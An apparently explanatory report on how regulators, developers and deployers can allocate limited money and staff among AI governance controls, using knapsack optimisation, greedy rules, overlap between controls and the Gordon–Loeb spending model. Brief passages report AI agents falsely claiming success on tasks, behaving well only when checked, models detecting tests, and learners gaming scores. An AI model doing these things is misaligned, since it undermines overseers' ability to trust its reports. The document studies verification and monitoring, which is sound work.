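# Allocating Limited Resources Among AI Governance Controls

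## The controls, the limits on them, and two ways to choose

AI governance is the rules, institutions and working practices that governments and companies use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Much of it consists of controls, which are measures to find, prevent or limit that harm. For example, a regulator can audit a company, a company can test a model before releasing it, and a bank can have an employee approve each loan decision that an AI system drafts. Controls cost money, and most take the time of people who are hard to hire. Governments and companies can't apply every control to every system, so they have to decide which controls to apply, to which systems, and how thoroughly.

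The decision is hard partly because little is known about what works. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists prioritising among AI's many risks as a key challenge for policymakers. It also says there is limited evidence that current risk management practices work in the real world.

### What the controls do

Some controls stop harm directly. In human review, a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) describes an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools) that buys supplies for a company. The agent can draft purchase orders, but a human must approve any purchase above 5,000 euros. Monitoring, the continuous observation of a system in use, also prevents harm if the software can block an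 action. If it can only log the action, it produces a record for someone to read later.

Other controls produce information. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or how often it gives unsafe medical advice. Red teaming is a kind of evaluation in which people or automated systems act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. But the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low.

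Documentation is a written record of how developers trained and tested a system and where it falls short, usually a "model card" or "system card". Incident reporting means collecting accounts of harms and near misses and following them up. Legal definitions can be narrower. In the European Commission's edition of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a "serious incident" has to lead to one of several listed results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, so a near miss doesn't count.

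Information reduces harm only when someone acts on it. A test's value of information is therefore how much its result is expected to improve a decision. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the companies had planned to release the models with the same safeguards regardless of the results, even good tests would have had no value for that decision.

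An audit is a formal examination of an organisation or an AI system against stated criteria, by someone other than the people who built it. People often confuse audits with evaluations, since many audits contain one. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "audit" for the formal process and "evaluation" for the test that auditors run on the model during it. Audits can also cover things that no model test can. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors of the leading AI developers examine each company's information security, the systems it uses only internally, and how it makes safety decisions.

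Audits can also deter. Deterrence is the harm avoided because an organisation expects a check, whether or not anyone carries it out. Brundage and colleagues suggest, without measuring the effect, that developers who anticipate an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. If they are right, the number of faults auditors find is a poor guide to what audits achieve, because a regulator whose audits find nothing may be wasting money or may have led developers to improve their safeguards beforehand.

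A cheaper control cannot always replace another. Koch argues that a check before the action suits cases where mistakes are hard to undo, software has the relevant facts in advance, and the rule is precise, such as "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders." For a rule that doesn't meet these conditions, such as "Supplier ranking should remain fair," Koch relies on careful design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

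### Money for six audits, staff for three

Suppose a regulator has $600,000 for audits this year and each audit costs $100,000. Its budget would cover six. But each audit also needs a team that understands AI models and security. The regulator has only three such teams, and each can finish one audit a year, so it can carry out only three audits.

The $600,000 is a budget constraint, a limit on the money available for controls. The shortage of teams is a capacity constraint, a limit on skilled staff, time, access or computing that money cannot lift in the period considered. Over three years, however, money can be used to train auditors, so the shortage becomes a budget constraint.

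The two limits call for different remedies, and shadow prices make the difference precise. A constraint's shadow price is the extra harm the decider could avoid if the constraint were one unit looser. In the example, a fourth team would allow a fourth audit, so the shadow price of a team is the harm that audit would avoid. Another $100,000 would not allow another audit, so the shadow price of money is zero if audits are the only control available. The regulator could still reduce harm by spending the unused $300,000 on a control that needs no audit team, such as a phone line for reporting incidents.

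AI auditing has capacity limits of this kind. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, ranging from limited checks that rely on information from the company to audits thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company. Each level costs more than the last, and the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible at any budget. Brundage and colleagues also list expanding the pool of audit providers without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges.

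### Expected loss and what a control removes

To compare controls, a decider needs a common measure of harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The AI Act's definition is nearly the same. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, and adding up the results for all possible harms gives the expected loss. Control effectiveness is the fraction of expected loss that a control removes, and residual risk is the risk left after the controls are in place.

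Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, a paper on measuring the risk of AI agents, gives an example in which a human approval process cuts an agent's unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20. Dixon estimates the effectiveness as 1 − 20/100, or 0.8. If each incident costs $5,000 on average (a figure added here for illustration), the calculation takes two lines:

- Expected loss without the control: 100 × $5,000 = $500,000 a year
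- Residual risk with the control: (1 − 0.8) × $500,000 = $100,000 a year

This simple estimate is easy to get wrong. The approval process may not have caused the whole fall in incidents, since the company may also have upgraded the agent or used it less. The estimate is also based on the number of incidents instead of the losses from them. Suppose 90 of the 100 incidents cost $1,000 each and the other ten cost $41,000 each, for the same total of $500,000. If the approvers catch 80 of the small ones and none of the large ones, the number of incidents falls by 80 per cent but the loss falls by only 16 per cent.

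Effectiveness figures do not simply add up, either. Suppose two controls would each remove half of the expected loss on their own. Together they remove all of it if they catch entirely different failures, but only half if they catch the same ones. Overlap is the degree to which two controls catch the same failures. It matters a good deal for "defence in depth", the common practice of layering safeguards so that one catches what another misses, because that practice depends on the layers failing in different places.

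### Who chooses, and who bears the harm

Residual risk often falls on people who had no say in the controls. How much that distorts the choice of controls depends on who makes it, and AI governance has three main decision-makers.

A regulator chooses whom to check. Its stated aim is to reduce harm to everyone, and it has to consider how its checks deter organisations it never visits. A developer chooses safety measures for a model or system it builds, and wants to sell the product as well as make it safe. A deploying organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, chooses safeguards for its own use of a system, usually one built by someone else. These three roughly correspond to the AI Act's "market surveillance authority", "provider" and "deployer".

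Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50,000 a year and removes $200,000 of expected loss. Of that loss, $20,000 would fall on the developer, through lost customers and lawsuits, and $180,000 on outsiders. A regulator counting everyone's losses would want the safeguard, because the loss it removes is four times its cost. A developer counting only its own losses would decline, because it would spend $50,000 to save $20,000.

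Economists call this a market failure. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, where the victims bear much of the harm. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Liability law can narrow the gap. If courts made the developer in the example pay half of the total loss, the safeguard would save it $100,000 and be worth buying. But AI harms are often hard to trace to a particular design choice, and it is uncertain how well existing liability law will handle them.

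The deciders also know different things. NIST observes that a developer often has no information about how customers will use its system, while a deployer may not realise that its particular use carries risks the developer never considered. They may also slant what they tell each other. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) models a deployer that has to declare which situations its system will face, so that auditors can test the system in them. The deployer can improve its chance of passing by declaring more of the easy situations, without changing the system.

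Regulators can also pursue the wrong goal. Suppose an AI system has deteriorated and now fails on 5 per cent of tasks, while human staff would fail on 2 per cent. Over 1,000 tasks, switching to the staff avoids 30 failures. If each failure costs $1,000, that saves $30,000, so the switch is worthwhile only if the staff add less than $30 to the cost of each task. A regulator that counts only AI incidents will favour the switch however much the staff cost. The numbers are illustrative, but deVadoss proves the result in general form, and it applies to any incident count that leaves out the cost of the fallback.

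### Checklists, optimisation and the tiers between

In checklist-based compliance, an organisation meets a fixed list of requirements. Each item is judged either done or not done, and nobody weighs one item against another. The advantages are that the organisation knows in advance what it has to do, an inspector can verify it quickly, every company faces the same demands, and nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster. The people who drafted a good list may also have done plenty of weighing when they chose its items.

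In optimisation, the decider looks for the set of controls that leaves the least expected loss within the available money and staff. This means comparing what the next dollar or hour would achieve in each control. If an engineer's next hour would prevent more harm in red teaming than in paperwork, it should go to red teaming, and so should further hours until the advantage disappears. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs? (2025)* describes developers' allocation of scarce red-teaming effort as an optimisation problem. Targeting applies the same reasoning to checks, sending them where they are predicted to find or prevent the most harm. Somebody has to supply the numbers for optimisation, and a precise calculation with bad numbers can lead to worse choices than a sensible list.

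In the purchasing agent example, the company has 100 hours of human review each year. Suppose an hour spent on small purchases prevents $30 of loss and an hour spent on large ones prevents $400. A company that spends all its hours on small purchases can still meet a checklist requirement for human review, but one optimising to prevent loss would move those hours to large purchases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about budgets, with elaborate review of low-stakes actions as its example of misspent money.

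NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that its suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist" and tells users to prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. But it gives no formula for this, so an organisation could follow it faithfully without calculating an expected loss.

Risk tiers lie between the two approaches. The AI Act has four, and the Council of the EU gives social scoring as an example of unacceptable risk, recruitment and granting loans as high risk, chatbots as limited risk, and spam filters as minimal risk. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". Sorting uses into tiers is a rough form of optimisation because it directs effort towards the larger risks. Within a tier, the duties work much more like a checklist. For example, two recruitment systems can be in the same tier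 even if one screens a hundred times as many applicants.

Developers also use tiers. Under OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology requires security controls and safeguards, and at "Critical" the company halts further development until stricter standards are met. Developers' frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power. A company can therefore know its model's tier without knowing how much the required safeguards reduce expected loss.

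### What kinds of evidence there are

No AI regulator or company seems to have run a checklist and an optimised allocation side by side and compared the harm that followed, so the case for either approach in AI governance has to rest on less direct evidence.

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, which may be open to dispute even when the proofs are sound. For example, deVadoss derives a limit on how much failure a misleading declaration can hide, but the limit holds only where the regulator can observe the system's real traffic and penalise the deployer. Simulations show how a rule performs in a world the researcher has built, which helps when the mathematics is too complex to solve by hand. All the numerical results in deVadoss's paper come from synthetic data, and none involve a language model or working product.

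Experiments and inspection records from other fields, such as pollution control and workplace safety, come closest to measuring how checks affect real organisations. Their findings may not transfer to AI because, unlike a factory, an AI system can change its behaviour overnight through a software update, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Expert estimates supply numbers where records are missing, as they often are for rare and severe AI harms, but their accuracy depends on the experts' judgement.

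Evidence from AI governance practice is directly relevant, but it mostly documents effort. For instance, staffing figures for the EU's AI Office can show how tight a capacity constraint is, but not whether the staff are checking the right companies.

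## Choosing a set of controls as an optimisation problem

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack. Each item has a weight and a value, and the hiker wants the most valuable load the bag can hold. In AI governance, the items are controls, a control's weight is its cost, and its value is the harm it prevents. In the basic version, the decision-maker adopts each control, such as an audit, in full or not at all. Controls also use staff time, so the chosen set must fit within both the budget and the staff hours available. Problems like this, in which some of the answers must be whole numbers, belong to a branch of mathematics called integer programming.

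In an invented example, a developer expects its AI system to cause $10 million of harm over the next year without controls. The developer has $700,000 and 36 staff-weeks to spend, and six controls to choose from.

| Control | Cost | Staff-weeks | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | $400,000 | 20 | 30% |
| Evaluations | $300,000 | 16 | 25% |
| Red teaming | $250,000 | 12 | 20% |
| Monitoring | $200,000 | 4 | 18% |
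| Incident reporting | $100,000 | 8 | 15% |
| Documentation | $150,000 | 10 | 4% |

All six controls together would cost $1.4 million and take 70 staff-weeks, about twice what the developer has. Of the 64 possible sets of controls, counting the empty one, 32 fit within both limits.

### How effects combine

The effectiveness figures for the audit, incident reporting and monitoring add up to 63 per cent, but the three together would remove less than that because they overlap.

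The usual way to allow for this is to multiply what each control lets through. The audit removes 30 per cent of the expected loss, so it lets 70 per cent through. If incident reporting removes 15 per cent of whatever is left, the two let through 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595 of the loss. Together they remove 40.5 per cent, not 45. The missing 4.5 points are the overlap (0.30 × 0.15). For any number of controls with effectiveness e₁, e₂ and so on:

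- Fraction removed = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

The formula assumes that the controls work independently, meaning that each control removes the same fraction of what the others miss as it would of the whole. This is a strong assumption, and there is good evidence against it in some settings.

Multiplication makes the search harder, because a control's contribution depends on which others the developer has already picked. Incident reporting removes 15 points of loss on its own but only 10.5 after an audit. Logarithms solve this, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Give each control a score of −ln(1 − e), which comes to 0.357 for the audit, 0.288 for evaluations, 0.223 for red teaming, 0.198 for monitoring, 0.163 for incident reporting and 0.041 for documentation. A control's score stays the same whatever else is in the set, and the set with the highest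 total score lets the least harm through. The developer's problem is now an ordinary knapsack problem, with x = 1 for each control it picks and x = 0 for each it leaves out:

- Maximise s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₆x₆, where s is a control's score
- Keep the total cost at or below $700,000
- Keep the total staff time at or below 36 weeks

Raising e (the mathematical constant, about 2.718) to minus the total score converts the score back into the fraction of the expected loss that the controls let through. The audit, incident reporting and monitoring score 0.718 in total, and e to the power of −0.718 is 0.488, so together they let through 48.8 per cent of the expected loss and remove 51.2 per cent.

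### The best set and some worse ones

No other set within the limits removes as much. The table compares it with what three simpler methods would choose.

| Method | Controls chosen | Cost | Staff-weeks | Loss removed | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best set | Audit, incident reporting, monitoring | $700,000 | 32 | 51.2% | $4.88m |
| Greedy, by effect per dollar | Incident reporting, monitoring, evaluations | $600,000 | 28 | 47.7% | $5.23m |
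| Greedy, by effect per staff-week | Monitoring, incident reporting, red teaming, documentation | $700,000 | 34 | 46.5% | $5.35m |
| List beginning with documentation and audit | Documentation, audit | $550,000 | 30 | 32.8% | $6.72m |

A greedy rule repeatedly picks the control with the most effect per dollar among those that still fit the budget. Here it picks incident reporting, then monitoring, then evaluations. That leaves $100,000, and the cheapest remaining control costs $150,000. The rule does not reverse earlier choices, so it cannot replace evaluations with the audit, a swap that would use the remaining $100,000 and avoid another $348,500 of harm.

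The list does much worse, leaving $1.84 million more expected harm than the best set. After documentation and the audit, the developer has $150,000 and six staff-weeks left. Incident reporting fits the remaining budget but needs eight staff-weeks, while monitoring needs only four but costs $200,000, so the developer has to stop.

This is a fault in the order of the list. A list that began with incident reporting, monitoring and the audit would give the best set. One that began with incident reporting, evaluations and red teaming would remove 49.0 per cent, more than either greedy rule does. Someone with good judgement could write either list without calculating anything. So the example shows how much the order can matter, but not how well real checklists are ordered.

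There may be a good reason to put documentation first that the formula leaves out: auditors might find more when they have good records to work from. But the effect would have to be large, raising the audit's effectiveness from 30 to about 49 per cent, for documentation and the audit together to match the best set.

The best set also depends on estimates that could be wrong. If the audit's true effectiveness is below about 27 per cent, just over three percentage points less than estimated, incident reporting, evaluations and red teaming become the best set. Near that threshold, though, the two sets are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one would add little harm. If the audit's effectiveness were 25 per cent, choosing the audit anyway would leave $127,500 more harm than the best alternative, out of $10 million.

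A computer can check 64 sets instantly, but with 30 controls there are over a billion. Software for integer programming avoids checking them all. It first drops the yes-or-no requirement and solves the easier problem in which the developer can buy fractions of a control. In the example, the best purchase is then incident reporting, monitoring, evaluations and two-fifths of the red teaming, which would remove 52.2 per cent. Allowing fractions can only help, so no set of whole controls can remove more than 52.2 per cent. In a method called branch and bound, the software calculates ceilings like this for groups of sets and discards any group whose ceiling is below what the best set found so far would remove.

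### What another dollar or week is worth

The best set leaves four staff-weeks unused, so the shadow price of staff time is zero. It uses all the money, but an extra $100,000 would not help because no better set costs $800,000 or less. With an extra $150,000, the developer could replace incident reporting with red teaming and remove 54.1 per cent of the harm, avoiding another $287,000.

When each control must be funded in full or not at all, the harm avoided rises in steps as the budget grows. A shadow price taken from the easier problem, which allows controls to be partly funded, can therefore mislead. In that problem, an extra dollar avoids about $4.27 of harm by paying for slightly more red teaming. A manager who used that figure to request another $100,000 would promise $427,000 of avoided harm, but the money would avoid none because it is too little to reach the next step.

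Suppose now that two people leave and the developer has only 30 staff-weeks. The audit, incident reporting and monitoring together need 32, so the developer can no longer run all three. The best set that fits is incident reporting, monitoring and evaluations, which leaves $100,000 unspent. A larger budget would not help, because every better set needs more than 30 staff-weeks. Two more staff-weeks would avoid $348,500 of harm.

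*Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (2020) applies a knapsack calculation to a health care case. The calculation selected the same two security measures with a budget of 40 as with a budget of 100, so the extra money had no value in the model. But the case was very small, and the software took the first of four solutions that tied for best.

Shadow prices can also steer an AI system while it runs. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes an agent with a limited budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. The agent maximises its reward minus a shadow price for each token it uses. While it has plenty of tokens left, the price is close to zero and the agent can explore several lines of reasoning and check its work thoroughly. As the budget runs down, the price rises and the agent becomes briefer. If it finishes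 with tokens to spare, the price was zero throughout. The drawback for governance is that the agent checks its work less when tokens run short.

### How far the greedy rule can be trusted

Greedy rules remain popular because they are easy to explain and quick to run. They also work with more kinds of overlap than the logarithm method, which requires independence. They come with a guarantee as long as returns diminish, meaning that a control never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. The product formula has it, and so do many models in which some controls overlap more than others. In those models, the decision-maker has to recalculate each control's gain after every choice.

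If every control costs the same, the greedy rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best set achieves. According to *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021), no method that runs in reasonable time can guarantee more in general.

When controls have unequal costs, the plain rule has no performance guarantee. Suppose one control costs $10,000 and removes 2 per cent of the loss, while another costs the whole $700,000 budget and removes 90 per cent. The rule selects the cheaper control first because it has more effect per dollar. The remaining $690,000 is then too little to buy the other control, so the developer removes 2 per cent of the loss instead of 90.

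The textbook remedy is to take the better of the greedy set and the best single control. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β\*≈0.42944* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proves that this method always achieves at least 42.9 per cent of the best possible result, and that no higher guarantee holds for it. In the paper's worst cases, the best set contains two large items that each take up about 46 per cent of the budget. The greedy rule keeps buying cheap items that each duplicate a small part of the large ones, until neither large item fits.

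Such cases are unusual. Baliga and colleagues show that the guarantee improves when every item is small compared with the budget. If no control costs more than a tenth of the budget, the greedy rule alone achieves at least 59 per cent of the best result, and if none costs more than a quarter, at least 53 per cent. In the six-control example, the audit costs 57 per cent of the budget, and the greedy rule can miss items that large. The greedy set still achieves 93 per cent of the best set's result.

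When the next control on the ranking doesn't fit, the decider should skip it and look further down, because stopping there lowers the guarantee from 42.9 to 35.8 per cent. A slightly more careful method is to find, after each greedy step, the single control that would most improve the set, even if that control ranks poorly per dollar. *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019) proves that this guarantees half of the best result. In the example, this method finds the best set. After incident reporting and monitoring, the developer has $400,000 left, and the audit is the most useful addition.

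These guarantees for unequal costs apply only when there is a single limit, so they don't cover separate limits on money and staff time. They also fail when controls depend on one another. An incident-reporting line may prevent almost nothing until the company hires someone to investigate the reports, when both become valuable. Returns then increase instead of diminishing, and a greedy rule might reject each control because it looks useless alone.

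### Published uses

Cyber security has used these methods for longer than AI governance has. Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, studied an organisation choosing among seven security controls to protect against twelve software weaknesses. They changed the basic problem in two ways that would also be useful for AI. First, the organisation could choose one of several levels for each control, from basic to thorough. Second, they tried to protect the weakest point as well as possible, rather than minimise total expected loss, because an attacker can choose where to strike.

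They also counted indirect costs, such as slower work or staff finding ways around an annoying safeguard. With no indirect costs, a plain knapsack calculation did as well as their preferred method, which first used game theory to decide how to apply each control. As indirect costs rose, the plain calculation fell further behind because it could only accept or reject each level of a control for the whole organisation, while the preferred method could apply a strict version to the most sensitive machines and a lighter one elsewhere. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a yes-or-no knapsack to choose which security fixes a team should make in its next planning cycle.

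For AI itself, three proposals use closely related mathematics. None has evidence from a real regulator or company that its way of allocating effort reduces harm.

The proposal closest to regulation, *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026), concerns training data. It borrows from finance, where regulators cap the risk a bank can take and let the bank choose its investments within the cap. A company would choose what share of its training data comes from each category, such as billing records or location traces, to get the most accurate model while keeping a risk score below the regulator's cap. Risk is the constraint here, whereas the six-control problem was to minimise harm within a budget.

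The risk score is a weighted sum of three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how much the model's performance differs between groups of people
- defects in the data's origin, consent records, privacy and quality
- how much performance changes when conditions change

The regulator sets the weights. It can also ban some categories of data and set a minimum or maximum share for others. Because shares are fractions, the company avoids the difficulty of yes-or-no choices. But no formula gives a model's accuracy from its mix of data, so the company has to train and test a model on each mix it wants to consider.

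Yalta and Yalta illustrate this with an invented telephone company that decides which customers can pay for a handset in instalments. The company takes 40 per cent of its data from payment history and only 5 per cent from detailed traces of customers' behaviour. Yalta and Yalta give this mix a risk of 0.081, below a cap of 0.10, but their own scores and weights give about 0.023. They also describe a 10 per cent limit on behavioural data as binding, although the mix uses only half of that. With the correct sums, neither the cap nor the limit constrains the mix, so the example doesn't show a regulator's rules changing what a company does. In a second example, about recommending products, they state a risk of 0.076 where their figures give about 0.031. The risk score also doesn't measure expected loss, since a risk of 0.05 could mean $5,000 of harm in one company and $5 million in another.

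*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the greedy rule to choose whom to audit. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Some may try to raise the score their rewards depend on without improving the model where it matters. In an experiment with 30 simulated participants, 30 per cent did this by training only on the kinds of images that counted towards the public score. Accuracy on those images rose from 86.8 to 97.2 per cent, while accuracy on the rest, which the public score left out, fell from 89.8 to 86.2 per cent.

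If an operator can run only a fixed number of audits, Kim and colleagues would start with the participant whose audit is expected to reduce this kind of gaming most, then keep adding whichever participant brings the largest further reduction. The 63 per cent guarantee applies because they assume diminishing returns and that every audit takes the same resources. But the operator needs to estimate how much each audit would achieve, which depends partly on how participants react to the prospect of an audit. The experiments in the main paper test how well partial audits measure the damage, but don't test the greedy rule. Across repeated samples of participants, the measurements varied less as the audited share rose from 10 to 50 per cent.

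The third proposal has almost the same form as the six-control problem. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, considers personal AI agents that handle tasks over weeks or months and report their own results. An agent may claim success when it has failed. The owner can check its claims in several ways, such as reading a log of the tools it used or running a test, and each check has a cost and a probability of catching a false claim. Su multiplies the probabilities that the checks miss a false claim and picks the checks that make the product smallest within a budget. By this calculation, if three checks each catch half of all false claims, one in eight gets past all three. The system also randomly varies which claims it checks, so that the agent can't behave well only when it expects a check.

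Su solves the problem with a greedy rule based on logarithms and doesn't mention the comparison with the best single check. There is little reason to risk a poor choice of checks here, because the same system chooses the agent's other settings by trying all 270 combinations and could try every combination of a few checks just as easily.

Su's simulation covered 20 runs of 3,000 tasks. Without verification, the share of claimed successes that were false rose from 11.5 to 13.7 per cent, and the value to the owner, after paying the agent's bonuses, fell by 8.7 per cent. This suggests that checking was worthwhile in the simulated world, but Su didn't compare the greedy rule with another way of choosing checks. An experiment with real language models can't settle this either, because at most 1.7 per cent of the claims in any group across its 240 runs were false, which left very few for checks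 to catch.

### Testing the independence assumption

Su's calculation and the six-control example both assume that controls fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much can depend on this assumption. If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion when the failures are independent. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as with a single safeguard.

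Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but also differ notably. Their analysis was theoretical and did not measure how often techniques fail together. They also concluded that a less reliable safeguard can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from the safeguards already in place.

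In 1986, Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program to test whether the versions would fail independently. If they did, a majority vote among them would almost always be right. But people with similar training tend to misunderstand the same things, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the faulty versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict.

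Different AI models can also make the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises a study by Nogueira and colleagues that gave 224 programming problems to twelve AI models. Programs from different models often failed the same tests, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. This makes it harder to rely on several good models to check one another's work.

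Researchers have also measured how much a panel of AI judges knows collectively. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families, mainly on judging how the meanings of two sentences relate. The nine carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and going beyond five added almost nothing. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers AI judges for online shopping data, uses a simple formula for this. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is:

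- n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Twenty-one judges with a correlation of 0.36 are worth about 2.6 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that figure above 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving new instructions to a model already in use.

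These studies compare very similar checks. An audit and an incident-reporting line may have less in common than two language models do, but evaluations and red teaming by the same team on the same model could easily miss the same problems. None of these studies measured the overlap between different kinds of governance control, so the size of the error in the product formula is unknown.

A small correlation would be enough to change the result in the six-control example. Suppose monitoring and incident reporting tend to catch the same failures, while the other controls remain independent. Under full independence, monitoring would catch 18 per cent of the harm that incident reporting catches. If it caught more than about 39 per cent of that harm, the best set would change from the audit, incident reporting and monitoring to incident reporting, evaluations and red teaming. That threshold corresponds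 to a correlation of 0.23, which is lower than the average among the shopping judges. Uneven overlap is more likely to lead to a bad choice than a similar degree of overlap among all six controls, which would make every set remove less harm than the formula predicts but might change the ranking little.

A developer can allow for uneven overlap by splitting the expected loss into types of failure and estimating each control's effect on each type. Suppose half of the $10 million comes from misuse and half from malfunctions, and that monitoring and incident reporting reduce only the loss from misuse. Monitoring removes 18 per cent of the total loss, which is 36 per cent of the misuse loss, and incident reporting removes 15 per cent of the total, which is 30 per cent of the misuse loss. Together they leave 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.448 of the misuse loss and all of the malfunction loss, so they remove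 27.6 per cent of the total rather than the 30.3 per cent that the simple formula gives. If the other controls work equally well against both types, the best set stays the same, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 2.2 percentage points to 0.3.

The logarithm method does not work when there are several types of failure, because the total is then a sum of products. Returns still diminish, so the greedy rule's guarantee still holds, and with only six controls the developer can check every set. However, with six controls and two types of failure, the developer needs twelve effectiveness estimates instead of six, and each has to come from test results, incident records or expert judgement.

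## How much to spend in total, and how to treat rare disasters

The developer in the six-control example had $700,000 to spend against an expected loss of $10 million. If it could hire freely, that budget was too small. The audit, evaluations, red teaming, monitoring and incident reporting together cost $1.25 million and cut the expected loss to $2.93 million, and each of the five saves more than it costs even when the developer adds it last. Adding documentation would cost another $150,000 but save only another $117,000, so the best total is $1.25 million.

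### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out a general version of this calculation for computer security. A company faces a loss of size L with probability v. Spending an amount z on security lowers the probability to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

- [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The first part is the reduction in expected loss, and z is the amount spent. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always helps, that each extra dollar helps less than the last, and that no amount of money removes the risk entirely. The company should then keep spending until the next dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. Economists call this setting marginal benefit equal to marginal cost.

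Suppose the expected loss is $10 million and each extra dollar spent removes the same percentage of the remaining loss. After spending z million dollars, the remaining loss is 10 × e^(−kz) million dollars, where a larger k means more effective spending. The total to spend is then z = ln(10k) ÷ k, the point at which the next dollar saves exactly one dollar.

| Share of remaining loss that each $1m removes | Best total spending | Expected loss left |
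|---|---|---|
| 10% (k = 0.1) | $0 | $10m |
| 18% (k = 0.2) | $3.47m | $5m |
| 24% (k = 0.27) | $3.68m | $3.68m |
| 63% (k = 1) | $2.30m | $1m |
| 99% (k = 5) | $0.78m | $0.2m |

Very weak controls aren't worth buying, and very strong ones remove most of the expected loss for little money. The best total is highest between these extremes, at $3.68 million, which is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that the 1/e ceiling holds for two broad families of S.

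The best total spend can be below the ceiling, so the ceiling is not a target. In one simple member of the first family, the best total never exceeds 25 per cent of the expected loss, and in the six-control example it is 12.5 per cent.

The model also suggests that the most vulnerable system does not always deserve the most money. In the second family, the best amount to spend first rises with vulnerability and then falls. In Gordon and Loeb's example, with L at $400,000, the company should spend nothing when v is below about 10 per cent, because the system is already fairly safe, or above about 70 per cent, because protecting it costs too much. In the first family, the best amount never falls as vulnerability rises. So the choice depends on how much loss the money would prevent, which cannot be determined from a vulnerability score alone.

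### When the ceiling fails

A short proof establishes the ceiling for both families on one condition, that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining loss than the dollars before it did. In the proof, W is the starting loss, z is the best amount to spend, and R is the loss left after spending it.

- At the best spending, the next dollar removes one dollar of loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains.
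- Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so W is at least R × e^(z/R).
- Therefore z/W is at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which can never exceed 1/e.

A developer that buys controls in order of effect per dollar roughly meets this condition if the controls are independent. It may not if they depend on each other. For example, the incident-reporting line achieves little until someone investigates the reports.

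Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that fits their assumptions. Willemson showed that it doesn't in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by constructing functions for which the best spending comes as close as you like to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Suppose spending $10 million would eliminate a $10 million expected loss, and spending $z million leaves a loss of $10 million × (1 − z/10)². The best choice is to spend $5 million, which leaves $2.5 million of loss. As spending approaches $10 million, each dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining loss, which breaks the condition in the proof.

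Willemson drops one technical requirement about smoothness and finds that optimal spending can then get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent of the loss. For example, if each dollar spent saved $1.01 until no loss was left, a company should spend about $9.9 million to eliminate a $10 million loss.

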